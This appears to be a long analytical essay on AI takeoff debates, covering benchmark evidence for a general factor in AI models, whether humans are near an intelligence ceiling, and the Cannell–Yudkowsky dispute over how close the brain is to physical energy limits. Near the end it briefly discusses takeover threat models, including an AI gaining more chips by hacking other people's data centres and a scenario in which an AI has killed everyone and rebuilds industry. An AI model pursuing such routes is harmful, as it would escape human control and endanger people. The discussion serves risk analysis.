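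The two views suggested different results from training a simple neural network on more and more data. If evolved modularity is a good guide to intelligence in general, the network should have gained only a few narrow skills, and engineers should have needed to design separate parts for abilities such as grammar and reasoning. If the universal learning hypothesis is right, one network should have picked up many abilities as it grew. OpenAI made each version of GPT much larger than the one before without designing such parts, and the models learned to write essays, translate and program. Cannell thinks this settled the question, though he believes the evidence against evolved modularity was already sufficient by 2015.

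Cannell is right about machines, since a general learner has acquired a wide range of abilities from data. The result is weaker evidence about brains. Cannell himself argues that training on human writing partly copies human minds. A network could then learn grammar from text even if its writers relied on a special mechanism for grammar. Yudkowsky's position also allowed for a good deal of learning. In the MIRI reply, he wrote that the brain's visual area probably has genetic machinery that makes it better at vision than ordinary cortex, but that some of this machinery needs visual experience in childhood to develop.

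Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with Cannell that the cortex and the structures that work with it form a general learning system. But unlike Cannell, he thinks this system does something fundamentally different from today's deep learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce its errors. He also thinks that similarities between activity in neural networks and activity in brains are weaker evidence than they seem. He won't explain the difference in public because he thinks the information could be dangerous, and he admits that readers therefore have no reason to believe him.

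This disagreement matters for takeoff. If Cannell is right, companies already have the essential method, and progress should roughly follow how much computing power they use. If Byrnes is right, someone may find a better method, and AI could then improve suddenly on existing hardware. The available evidence doesn't yet show who is right. If today's methods eventually learn from as little experience as people do, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. If they don't, it would be hard to tell whether they need a new method or just more computing power.

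### How much one factor explains

Researchers can test whether AI models, at least, differ along a single scale. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor, g, was responsible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the idea to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as the tests. Krakauer looks for the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If five benchmarks were unrelated, the best total would capture only about a fifth of that variation.

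It captured 90%. Other studies with more models and benchmarks also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models, and a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, analysed 591.

| Study | Test-takers | Number of tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical studies of people | Humans | Varies | 40–60% |
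| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and one factor explains more of the variation when there are fewer tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an exception, a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues that found separate abilities for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Even in that study, models that were better at comprehension tended to be better at the other two.

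Krakauer subtracted from each model's test scores what its release date would predict, and one factor still explained 77% of the remaining variation. A model that is strong for its age therefore tends to be strong on most tests, so the correlation between scores isn't only a result of newer models being better at everything. It doesn't show that models contain a single faculty of intelligence, because a company that spends more on training will tend to improve many skills at once. In Ilić and Gignac's data, model size alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

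Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months and 64% among later ones. He acknowledges that the last group contained only four models. Newer models also score close to the maximum on some older benchmarks, which leaves little variation for any factor to explain.

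His other evidence of specialisation is less convincing. After he removed the general factor, most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average correlation of −0.24, and he concluded that the factor had been hiding specialised abilities. But the factor weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. A model whose remaining score is above average on one benchmark must then be below average on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

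The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used single score for AI models, can't settle the question either, because it would produce a single ranking even if models had several unrelated abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the index from 41 benchmarks, using a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model rates as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable models do badly on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, puts capability and difficulty on one numerical scale from the start.

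A single scale works less well when it includes people as well as AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch's data and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so those benchmarks have no consistent place on one scale of difficulty. It scores every test-taker on four abilities instead. Kelly is therefore partly right. One number describes the differences among AI models fairly well but is a poor way to compare a model with a person.

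### Where models and people differ

To find out how the two differ, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. In a search task, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. In a card-sorting task, the rule for matching cards changes without warning. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025.

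The best models matched or beat people when the tests were in text, but did much worse with pictures. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, getting about 44% right on the text version, compared with 81% on the picture version in an earlier study. In the search task, people's main difficulty was remembering what they had done, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record but struggled to use it when it came as pictures. In one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

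Some models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy picture version of the search task, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. The other eight models showed no such pattern, or did relatively well where people did badly.

The human samples were tiny, with eleven people for two of the tests and nine for the text version of the third, and newer models may have closed some of these gaps. But the results show how a strong general factor can coexist with an odd set of strengths. Models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on general benchmarks. Their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no relation to their general benchmark averages, but correlated strongly with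 results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper. Although the ARC-AGI-2 correlation comes from only six models, it fits his complaint that ordinary benchmarks miss something.

When an AI's abilities are uneven, it is hard to say when it reached "roughly human-level". A model could be far better than people at programming and still make mistakes about pictures that a child would avoid. Two people could therefore disagree about how long the same takeoff took, because each measured from the point when AI matched humans at a different skill. An AI also doesn't have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. A model that was superb at finding security flaws could do a lot of harm even if it was poor at reading diagrams.

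### Whether people are near the ceiling

Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. He argues that intelligence probably has a limit because temperature, speed and other physical quantities all do. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think the limit is close to human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this kind of argument to saying that a supernova is harmless because its heat is finite.

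Chollet's essay offered evidence that the limit is near. If better brains brought much greater power, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world, which they don't. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky replied that the whole human range is narrow. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and it could hardly have contained complex new machinery. If an ability needed ten genetic parts, each found in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to refine the combination. Nearly everybody therefore shares the same complex abilities, and we can learn little from differences between people about what a different design could do. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee is not much more powerful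 than an average one, yet humans are far more powerful than both.

Chess and Go test this directly, and in both games the best human play was far below the limit. AlphaGo Zero's result also counts against Chollet's claim that civilisation sets the pace, because the program surpassed everything that generations of players had discovered together. Adding more people doesn't always help much. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong young players.

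A practitioner who accepts LeCun's explanation of why people are bad at chess should think it less likely that humans are near the ceiling in other fields. If people play badly because they can't hold enough possibilities in memory at once, they should also fall well short of the limit in any task that depends on searching through many possibilities. Planning, programming and designing molecules all seem to involve a good deal of this kind of search.

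Kelly's best point is that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking, he argues, because the experiments haven't been done. Waiting for experiments would slow a superintelligence down in medicine, but much less in fields such as mathematics and software, where a computer can check most of its work in seconds.

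## How close the brain is to the physical limits of computing

Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree by a factor of about 50,000 about how energy-efficient the brain is. Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell thinks it uses perhaps ten times more than the best possible computer of the same size and general kind. Most of the disagreement is about what the brain is computing, which has to be decided before doing the otherwise simple arithmetic.

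### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat if every arrangement of its bits has the same energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that some of this heat is unavoidable. As Physics World explains, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69.

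The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before erasure a bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0, so erasing it halves the number of possible states of the computer. The second law doesn't allow the number of possible states to fall overall, so the surroundings must gain possible states, which they do by getting slightly warmer.

At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often measure such energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the limit is just under 0.02 electronvolts. The heat is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, reported the first measurement. Physicists used a laser to make two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead and tracked the bead as it moved between them.

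Only erasing information requires this minimum energy. If a chip adds 3 and 4, keeps the 7 and discards the inputs, it has erased information, because the 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and could in principle use far less energy. Brains and all ordinary chips are irreversible, because they discard information as they go.

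Refrigeration doesn't get round the limit. A computer at a quarter of room temperature releases a quarter as much heat for each erased bit, but pumping that heat into a warm room takes at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

### The two estimates

Yudkowsky gave his figure in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue about attempts to forecast AI from biology. He justified it by saying that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again, but he showed no calculation.

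Yudkowsky contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's fuel. ATP synthase is close to 100% efficient and has existed for more than 1.5 billion years. Neurons are younger, and whatever gives people general intelligence is much younger still, so he expected the brain's software to be far from optimal too.

The comparison mixes two kinds of efficiency. ATP synthase converts energy from one form to another, so its efficiency is the share of the energy that ends up in ATP. The brain uses energy to compute, and nobody can work out how much of that energy was necessary without first specifying how much computation the brain did.

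Cannell tried to do that in a much longer analysis, *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He concluded that the brain is probably within about an order of magnitude of the limit on energy efficiency for its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of what a smaller brain with shorter wires could achieve. Both estimates apply only to irreversible computers. This is easy to miss because Cannell often wrote just "thermodynamic limits". He later agreed that he should have specified "limits for conventional computation".

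In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argued that Yudkowsky must have had irreversible computers in mind too, since the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with an exotic reversible machine. That reading is plausible, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's number wrong, because an irreversible machine could also be many times more energy-efficient than the brain if it erased fewer bits or used less energy to erase each one.

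The words "for its size" depend partly on an argument about cooling in which Cannell seems to have made a mistake. He divided 10 watts by a surface area of 0.01 square metres to get 1,000 watts per square metre, enough to boil the blood if the body didn't cool the brain. But a sphere with a volume of one litre, roughly the size of a brain, has a surface area of nearly 0.05 square metres. That gives about 200 watts per square metre and, by Cannell's formula, a temperature well below freezing. His broader point still holds, because a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 500°C if it could only radiate its heat away. But cooling explains the brain's actual size less well than he suggests.

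### What one synapse computes

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Cannell assumes that the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and that each handles a signal once every two seconds on average, which gives 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. He allows for up to 10¹⁵, since one signal may involve several steps of arithmetic. He assumes the brain uses 10 watts for this. (Yudkowsky uses 20 watts, which would double all the ratios below.) Each operation therefore uses between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 3 million to 30 million times the Landauer limit, an even larger gap than Yudkowsky's.

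But a synapse does more than erase one bit. Cannell compares it to a connection in an artificial neural network, which multiplies an incoming number by the connection's strength. A computer chip would represent both numbers as strings of 0s and 1s, but a synapse is analog, so the size of its signal depends on how many charged particles move. Each particle moves partly at random, so the synapse needs many of them for the noise to average out.

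We can reconstruct how many particles a multiplication needs from Cannell's assumptions. A signal made of N particles can take about N different values, or log₂ N bits. He assumes that each particle ends up in the wrong place about 6% of the time. At that rate, noise destroys about half of the bits, leaving a useful precision of ½ log₂ N. Eight bits of precision therefore takes 2¹⁶ particles, or 65,536, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. He allows 0.1 electronvolts for each particle, so one multiplication takes at least 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain uses only 6 to 60 times that minimum.

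Half a million times the Landauer limit is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, almost exactly Cannell's minimum for one multiplication. A brain that used that much energy on each synaptic operation would therefore be as efficient as Cannell thinks possible, so the two men can hold their positions without disagreeing about any measurement.

The table shows how the answer changes with the task that one synaptic operation is supposed to match.

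| Task that counts as one operation | Minimum energy (joules) | Energy the brain uses, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 million to 30 million |
| Erasing the two inputs of an 8-bit digital multiplication | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 200,000 to 2 million |
| A 5-bit analog multiplication | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 600 to 6,000 |
| An 8-bit analog multiplication | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 to 60 |
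| All of a synapse's work, done by 10,000 to 100,000 transistors | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.06 to 6 |

Cannell's result is very sensitive to the choice of eight bits, because each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles. He cites measurements from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, in which synapses average about five bits of precision. At that precision, a synapse could work with about a thousand particles, and the gap would be a hundred times wider.

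He defends eight bits on two grounds. First, artificial networks seem to need five to eight bits per connection while they learn, because learning adds up many small, noisy corrections. Second, even if most synapses are imprecise, the few precise ones use most of the energy and so dominate the average. He adds that the number of ions crossing the membrane in a typical transmission matches his prediction. The match shows only that synapses use as many ions as an 8-bit device would need, and a wasteful 5-bit device could use just as many.

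Yudkowsky objected to this in 2023, in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He wrote that a synapse passes on one signal by releasing about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and letting thousands of ions through a membrane, and that the cell then has to pump everything back. Because each step is irreversible, he couldn't see how the process could come within a factor of a thousand of the limit. He called the idea that a multiplication fundamentally needs 100,000 times the energy of erasing a bit "physical nonsense".

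Cannell answered that a synapse also has to store its strength and adjust it during learning. He estimated that doing this electronically would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using about 10 electronvolts once the wiring is included. On that comparison, the brain may already do better than any ordinary chip could. Yudkowsky replied that this still didn't explain why the redundancy was necessary.

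Cannell explains why an analog device needs thousands of particles, but he doesn't show that an ideal computer would be analog. A pseudonymous critic, DaemonicSigil, made this point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital machine that multiplied and then erased them would need to release only about 0.32 electronvolts. By that comparison, the brain uses 200,000 to 2 million times the minimum energy, a range that includes Yudkowsky's estimate.

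Cannell called the 0.32 figure nonsense because it doesn't account for how real multipliers work. His objection has merit, because a multiplier produces many intermediate results and must either erase them, which takes more energy, or run the calculation backwards to clear them, which makes it a partly reversible machine. The figure is a lower bound that an irreversible multiplier is unlikely to reach. But Cannell's own minimum is not a lower bound for digital machines, and he says that digital multipliers start to beat analog ones at about eight bits of precision.

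Another commenter questioned whether multiplications are the right thing to count. Simulating the gas in a container might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but nobody would say that the gas itself performs them. Similarly, a precise multiplication may be a good model of a synapse even if little of that precision contributes to thinking. Cannell replied that AI chips also waste much of their work, often by multiplying numbers close to zero, and people still rate them by operations per second. That rating is a fair way to compare pieces of hardware, but it doesn't show how much hardware a given thought requires.

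### Whether reliable computing costs more

Cannell also argues that any useful machine needs far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit. Random heat can flip a bit, but this happens less often when more energy separates the bit's two states. At 0.02 electronvolts, close to the Landauer limit, a switch ends up in the wrong state nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts this happens about one time in a hundred, and at 1 electronvolt almost never. A chip with billions of transistors that switch a billion times a second can't work if errors are frequent. Cannell therefore estimates that a reliable bit realistically needs about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit.

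DaemonicSigil replied that a machine doesn't have to lose all the energy it uses to hold a bit in place. Lifting a ball over a high wall takes a lot of energy, but most of it can be recovered as the ball comes down. A well-designed machine could similarly recover the energy and release only kT ln 2 as heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell answered that conventional computers lose all of this energy as heat each time, and that reversible computers are designed to recover it.

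In a second post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil simulated erasing a bit. A particle sits in one of two states with an energy wall between them. The machine lowers the wall, raises the energy of the unwanted state slowly enough for the particle to leave, then restores the wall. The chance of success approached certainty, and the average heat could come close to the Landauer limit if the process was slow enough.

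Cannell objected that moving the wall is also an operation that has to be reliable, so it must use the full amount of energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves the same way whatever the bit was, so moving it creates no new information to erase. They added that if it did, Landauer's own analysis would also be wrong.

DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument about the physics, but the engineering question is less clear. Cannell had quoted Michael Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, as saying that any reliable, irreversible device at room temperature must lose about 1 electronvolt per operation, "full stop, end of story". Frank then joined the discussion and qualified this, saying he had meant conventional designs, which discard the energy of each signal. He wrote that more elaborate methods can get closer to the limit, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out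 the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

So the factor of 50 describes existing technology, and a slower machine could do better. The brain is very slow. Even a fast neuron fires only a few hundred times a second, whereas a chip switches about a billion times a second, so a computer running at the brain's pace would have plenty of time for careful erasure.

### Whether wires have a minimum cost

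Cannell believes that communication within the brain uses about as much energy as the computing. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long and holding one bit, and a signal as a chain of copies from one tile to the next. If each copy takes between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt, sending a bit one millimetre takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Wires on real chips lose about this much energy, which he takes as strong support for the model. He then applies this estimate to the brain's roughly billion metres of nerve fibre. At about 10 bits a second, the fibres would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

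No law of physics sets a minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts this for light and superconductors, but he considers optical parts too bulky for short connections and superconductors impractical. DaemonicSigil replied that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that the argument had moved from the laws of physics to engineering convenience.

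In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, disputed the row-of-tiles model itself. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. Neighbouring stretches never hold different values, so the wire doesn't copy a bit from one stretch to the next and has no copies to erase.

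He attributed the losses on real chips to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. A wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, but chips use the same voltage for both because it is much easier. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about half a million times more energy than necessary.

Byrnes's explanation predicts almost the same loss as Cannell's. The energy is half the wire's capacitance (its capacity to store charge) times the voltage squared, which comes to about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre with his rounded inputs. Cannell's model matches real chips, but this is weak evidence for the model because the standard theory of wires matches them too.

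The two explanations have different implications for future chips. If Byrnes is right, engineers could cut the losses enormously by putting a tiny voltage converter beside each transistor, or by inventing a switch that works at a millivolt. Researchers have demonstrated some of these ideas in the laboratory. Byrnes thinks the physics is sound but doesn't expect commercial chips to use these ideas soon.

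The clearest counterexample to Cannell's floor came from spxtr, a commenter who works in nanoelectronics. They took the published specifications of a coaxial cable 100 metres long. A one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses more than 0.9 watts as heat along the cable. The signal that arrives is still billions of times stronger than the thermal noise, and Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost power by the bit rate and the cable's length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than a hundred times below Cannell's lowest figure. A weaker signal would use even less energy per bit, but it would carry fewer bits a second.

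Cannell replied that real coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, but spxtr pointed out that those figures include the electronics at each end and so don't measure the cable's own loss. Cannell's stronger reply was that he had meant a trade-off in which thicker wires lose less energy but take up more room, though he conceded that he should not have called his figure "fundamental". The cable in the example is about an inch thick, so a brain couldn't fit many of them. He also noted that the brain's insulated nerve fibres lose about 5 femtojoules per millimetre, not far from the figure for copper wires on chips. He argued that when evolution and engineers independently arrive at similar numbers, a real constraint probably limits both.

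That is suggestive, but two examples can't show where the constraint lies. Another commenter checked the engineering papers Cannell had taken the tiles from. In those papers, the energy estimate rises with wire length because each switch's output has to reach about four others, and the signal needs enough electrons to register at all of them. For long wires, the same papers use Byrnes's formula. Cannell had turned a shortcut for estimating the energy use of densely packed switches into a general rule about how signals travel.

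### The prize contest

A prize prompted much of this argument. In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered $250 to anyone who checked Cannell's technical claims in depth. The analysis had impressed him, but he admitted he couldn't tell whether it was correct. He promised to reward contributions that moved the debate forward, whichever side they supported, and more than a hundred comments followed.

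He announced the results that July in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had pressed both sides to say exactly what they disagreed about, each received $150. Cannell helped pay for the prizes.

Gietelink Oldenziel called himself a layman and wasn't judging who was right, so the awards don't show whose physics was correct. His change of mind is more informative. He had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk about it, and when he announced the contest he had found DaemonicSigil's first post unconvincing. By the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid, though he still considered many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important. Byrnes and spxtr, two of Cannell's main opponents, both gave up before reaching agreement with him.

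### Where the brain's energy goes

Neuroscientists have drawn up energy budgets for the brain by counting ions and calculating how much fuel a cell needs to pump them back. Cannell relies on one of the best known, a 2001 paper by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin on rodent grey matter. They estimated that 47% of the energy used for signalling goes on the electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres, and 34% on their effects at the receiving side of synapses.

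William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy budget differently in a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, separating communication (sending pulses and releasing neurotransmitter) from computation (what a neuron does with the signals it receives). They estimated that the human cortex uses 3.5 watts for communication and only 0.1 watts for computation.

Levy and Calvert's figures support Cannell's view that moving information takes a large part of the energy, but they fit less well with his assumption of 8-bit synapses. At 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each, 10¹⁴ multiplications a second would take at least 0.16 watts. Given how rough the estimates are, that is close to the 0.1 watts Levy and Calvert think the cortex uses for computation. But 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would take 1.6 watts, sixteen times their estimate. If that estimate is right, synapses either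 perform fewer operations than Cannell's upper estimate or are less precise than he assumes.

Levy and Calvert also found that neurons in the cortex compute about 100 million times less efficiently than the physical limit allows. That gap is far wider than Yudkowsky's estimate, mainly because they count the information a neuron extracts from its inputs. A neuron may receive thousands of signals before it fires once, so this count is much lower than one that assumes a precise multiplication at every synapse. Peer-reviewed neuroscience doesn't settle the dispute either, because neuroscientists also have to choose what to count.

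### Chips that copy the brain and chips that recycle energy

A machine that did the brain's work on less power would show more directly that the brain is not at the limit, but no such machine exists yet. By Cannell's estimate, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, can match the brain's raw arithmetic, but it draws about 30 times as much power. He expects ordinary chips to become only about three times more energy-efficient before miniaturisation reaches its limit.

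For a GPU, too, arithmetic takes less energy than moving data. Most of its data sits in memory chips centimetres away, and Cannell estimates that fetching an 8-bit number from there takes about 10⁻¹¹ joules. That is 100 to 1,000 times the energy the brain uses for an entire synaptic operation. A GPU saves energy by using each number many times once it has fetched it. If it had to fetch every connection in a brain-sized network from memory a hundred times a second, moving the data would take about 300 kilowatts.

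Neuromorphic chips avoid this by storing the strength of each connection where they use it, as synapses do, but they still use far more energy per operation than the brain. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer that draws up to 2,600 watts and can perform about 380 trillion synaptic operations a second. That works out at about 7 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, 70 to 700 times what the brain uses. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. These comparisons show how far current technology lags behind the brain, but they don't measure the brain's distance from the physical limit.

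In 2023 Cannell dismissed reversible computing as more or less the work of Frank and some graduate students. That description is out of date, because Frank has since joined a start-up, Vaire Computing. In 2025 the company tested a chip designed to recover part of the energy its circuits would normally waste, which is still very far from using thousands of times less energy.

Cannell's technical doubts about reversible machines are harder to dismiss. An irreversible chip erases small errors at every step. In a reversible chip, errors build up and eventually take energy to correct, and the chip also needs extra space for the information it can't discard. Frank agrees that these ideas need a lot more work before they are practical.

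### What would narrow the disagreement

Textbook physics rules out the unqualified version of Cannell's claim, because thermodynamics allows a machine to be hundreds of thousands of times more efficient than the brain. That doesn't mean anyone could build such a machine, let alone one that was also compact, irreversible and as good at learning as the brain.

The most useful measurement would be how much precision synapses need. Neuroscientists could reduce the amount of neurotransmitter that an animal's synapses release and see how much worse the animal learns. If learning hardly suffered, most of those 10,000 molecules would be redundant, as Yudkowsky suspects. If learning declined as quickly as Cannell's formula predicts, his higher minimum would look much more reasonable.

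Engineers could test the same minimum by building an irreversible device that stores, multiplies and updates an 8-bit number using less than 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Cannell has said that some designs could perform about ten times as many synaptic operations per joule as the brain, though nobody had built them when he wrote. If one worked as expected, the brain's energy efficiency would be at least ten times below the limit for conventional hardware, which is at the edge of what he considers likely.

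The right machine to compare the brain with depends on the question being asked, so measurement can't settle the choice. Cannell's comparison is suited to estimating what chip factories could produce in the next several years, while the Landauer limit is more relevant to what a superintelligence might eventually design.

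## Whether brain efficiency matters for the risk

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is close to the energy limit for a conventional computer of its size, and that AI is therefore unlikely to far surpass people soon after matching them. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, chips could match it and then improve another millionfold. That might take two decades at the usual pace of chip development, but an AI that improved its own hardware could do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it will have little improvement left to drive a fast takeoff.

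This conclusion applies only to a sudden takeoff on conventional hardware. It leaves out reversible and quantum computers because Cannell expects brain-sized ones to arrive only after AGI. He doesn't deny that AI can surpass people, and he points out that a digital mind could copy itself, share skills with its copies, grow larger than a skull allows and run much faster than neurons do. He thinks that with chips as energy-efficient as the brain, the world could eventually power as many as a trillion brain-sized agents.

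The same reasoning suggests that AGI could come sooner. If the brain has too little energy to do an enormous amount of computation, matching it shouldn't take an enormous computer. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a company that knew how the brain learns could train a brain-sized model in about a month on roughly 1,000 GPUs, for about $1 million.

### The price of a wasteful machine

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an AI could be a brain the size of a factory, with a power station large enough to run it. A commenter on Cannell's analysis made a similar point by comparing planes with birds. Birds fly a long way on few calories, but jet fuel is cheap and planes are much faster, so a plane can be more useful than a bird without being more efficient. Someone who had studied only the efficiency of birds would have expected aviation to develop slowly.

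In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes wrote that an AGI using 1,000 times as much power as a human brain would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Data centres typically draw about twice as much power as the chips inside them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, but even $4 an hour is well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

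Cannell's own estimate is lower still, at about 1 kilowatt per agent for an early AGI on GPUs, or around $2,000 a year for power and cooling. Renting the chips would cost more than the electricity, at $5,000 to $20,000 a year in total. He agrees that energy is probably not a tight constraint on early AGI that is no smarter than people, except in robots, since a robot that carries its own computer can't draw 20 kilowatts.

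He also argues that adding GPUs mostly gives more copies of a mind, each running at about the same speed. But his figures suggest that electricity isn't what makes a faster mind hard to achieve. He estimates that brain-like hardware running a thousand times as fast as the brain would draw about 10 kilowatts, which would cost $1 an hour for a thousand hours' worth of thinking. The obstacle is that nobody has built such hardware.

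### Faster routes than better chips

Byrnes's more basic objection is that better chips were never a likely cause of a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasts days, weeks or at most months, there isn't time to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. An AI could improve more quickly through better code, more training or more of the existing chips, which it might get by hacking into other people's data centres. None of these routes depends on how close the brain is to a physical limit.

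Cannell answers that brain efficiency is evidence about software too. Evolution refined the brain's wiring and its way of learning over the same period as its hardware, so he expects both to be good. For example, people recognise a complex scene in 0.1 to 1 second, and each step of neural processing takes about 10 milliseconds. The brain therefore needs only a dozen to a hundred steps, which he considers close to the minimum.

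One commenter replied that evolution could only have found methods that suit slow hardware. A method that needed 1,000 steps in a row but much less work overall would be useless to a brain, since it would take ten seconds to recognise a predator. A computer could run it in an instant. Nobody knows whether such methods exist for vision, let alone for planning or reasoning. Cannell's evidence shows that the brain's software suits the brain, but it doesn't rule out better software for computers.

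Byrnes also thinks that brain-level efficiency would be dangerous enough. An AI that mastered synthetic biology could fill warehouses with living brains grown in vats, with each brain too big for a person to carry and cooled by chilled liquid. Cannell objected that these brains would take too long to train. Byrnes still considers them relevant to at least one scenario, in which an AI has already killed everyone and has decades to rebuild industry before its last chips fail.

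### What could still limit a superintelligence

Although Cannell accepts that electricity for one AGI is cheap, he thinks the world's power supply would limit a superintelligence. He takes 5 terawatts as a generous figure for that supply. All of it would run only 250 million of Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machines. At Cannell's own figure of 1 kilowatt each, it would run 5 billion, somewhat fewer than the number of people alive. He concludes that AI on GPUs can't do much more computing than all human brains together without more power stations or much better chips.

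Both men agree that chips are scarcer than power. Cannell wrote in 2023 that Nvidia was making only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year and that this was by far the tightest bottleneck. Production has since risen sharply, but demand has grown too. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

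Under these limits, AI could not expand indefinitely within weeks. Whether the limits make people safe depends on how many brains' worth of computing a hostile AI would need and how many the world's chips already provide.

### How much computing a brain does

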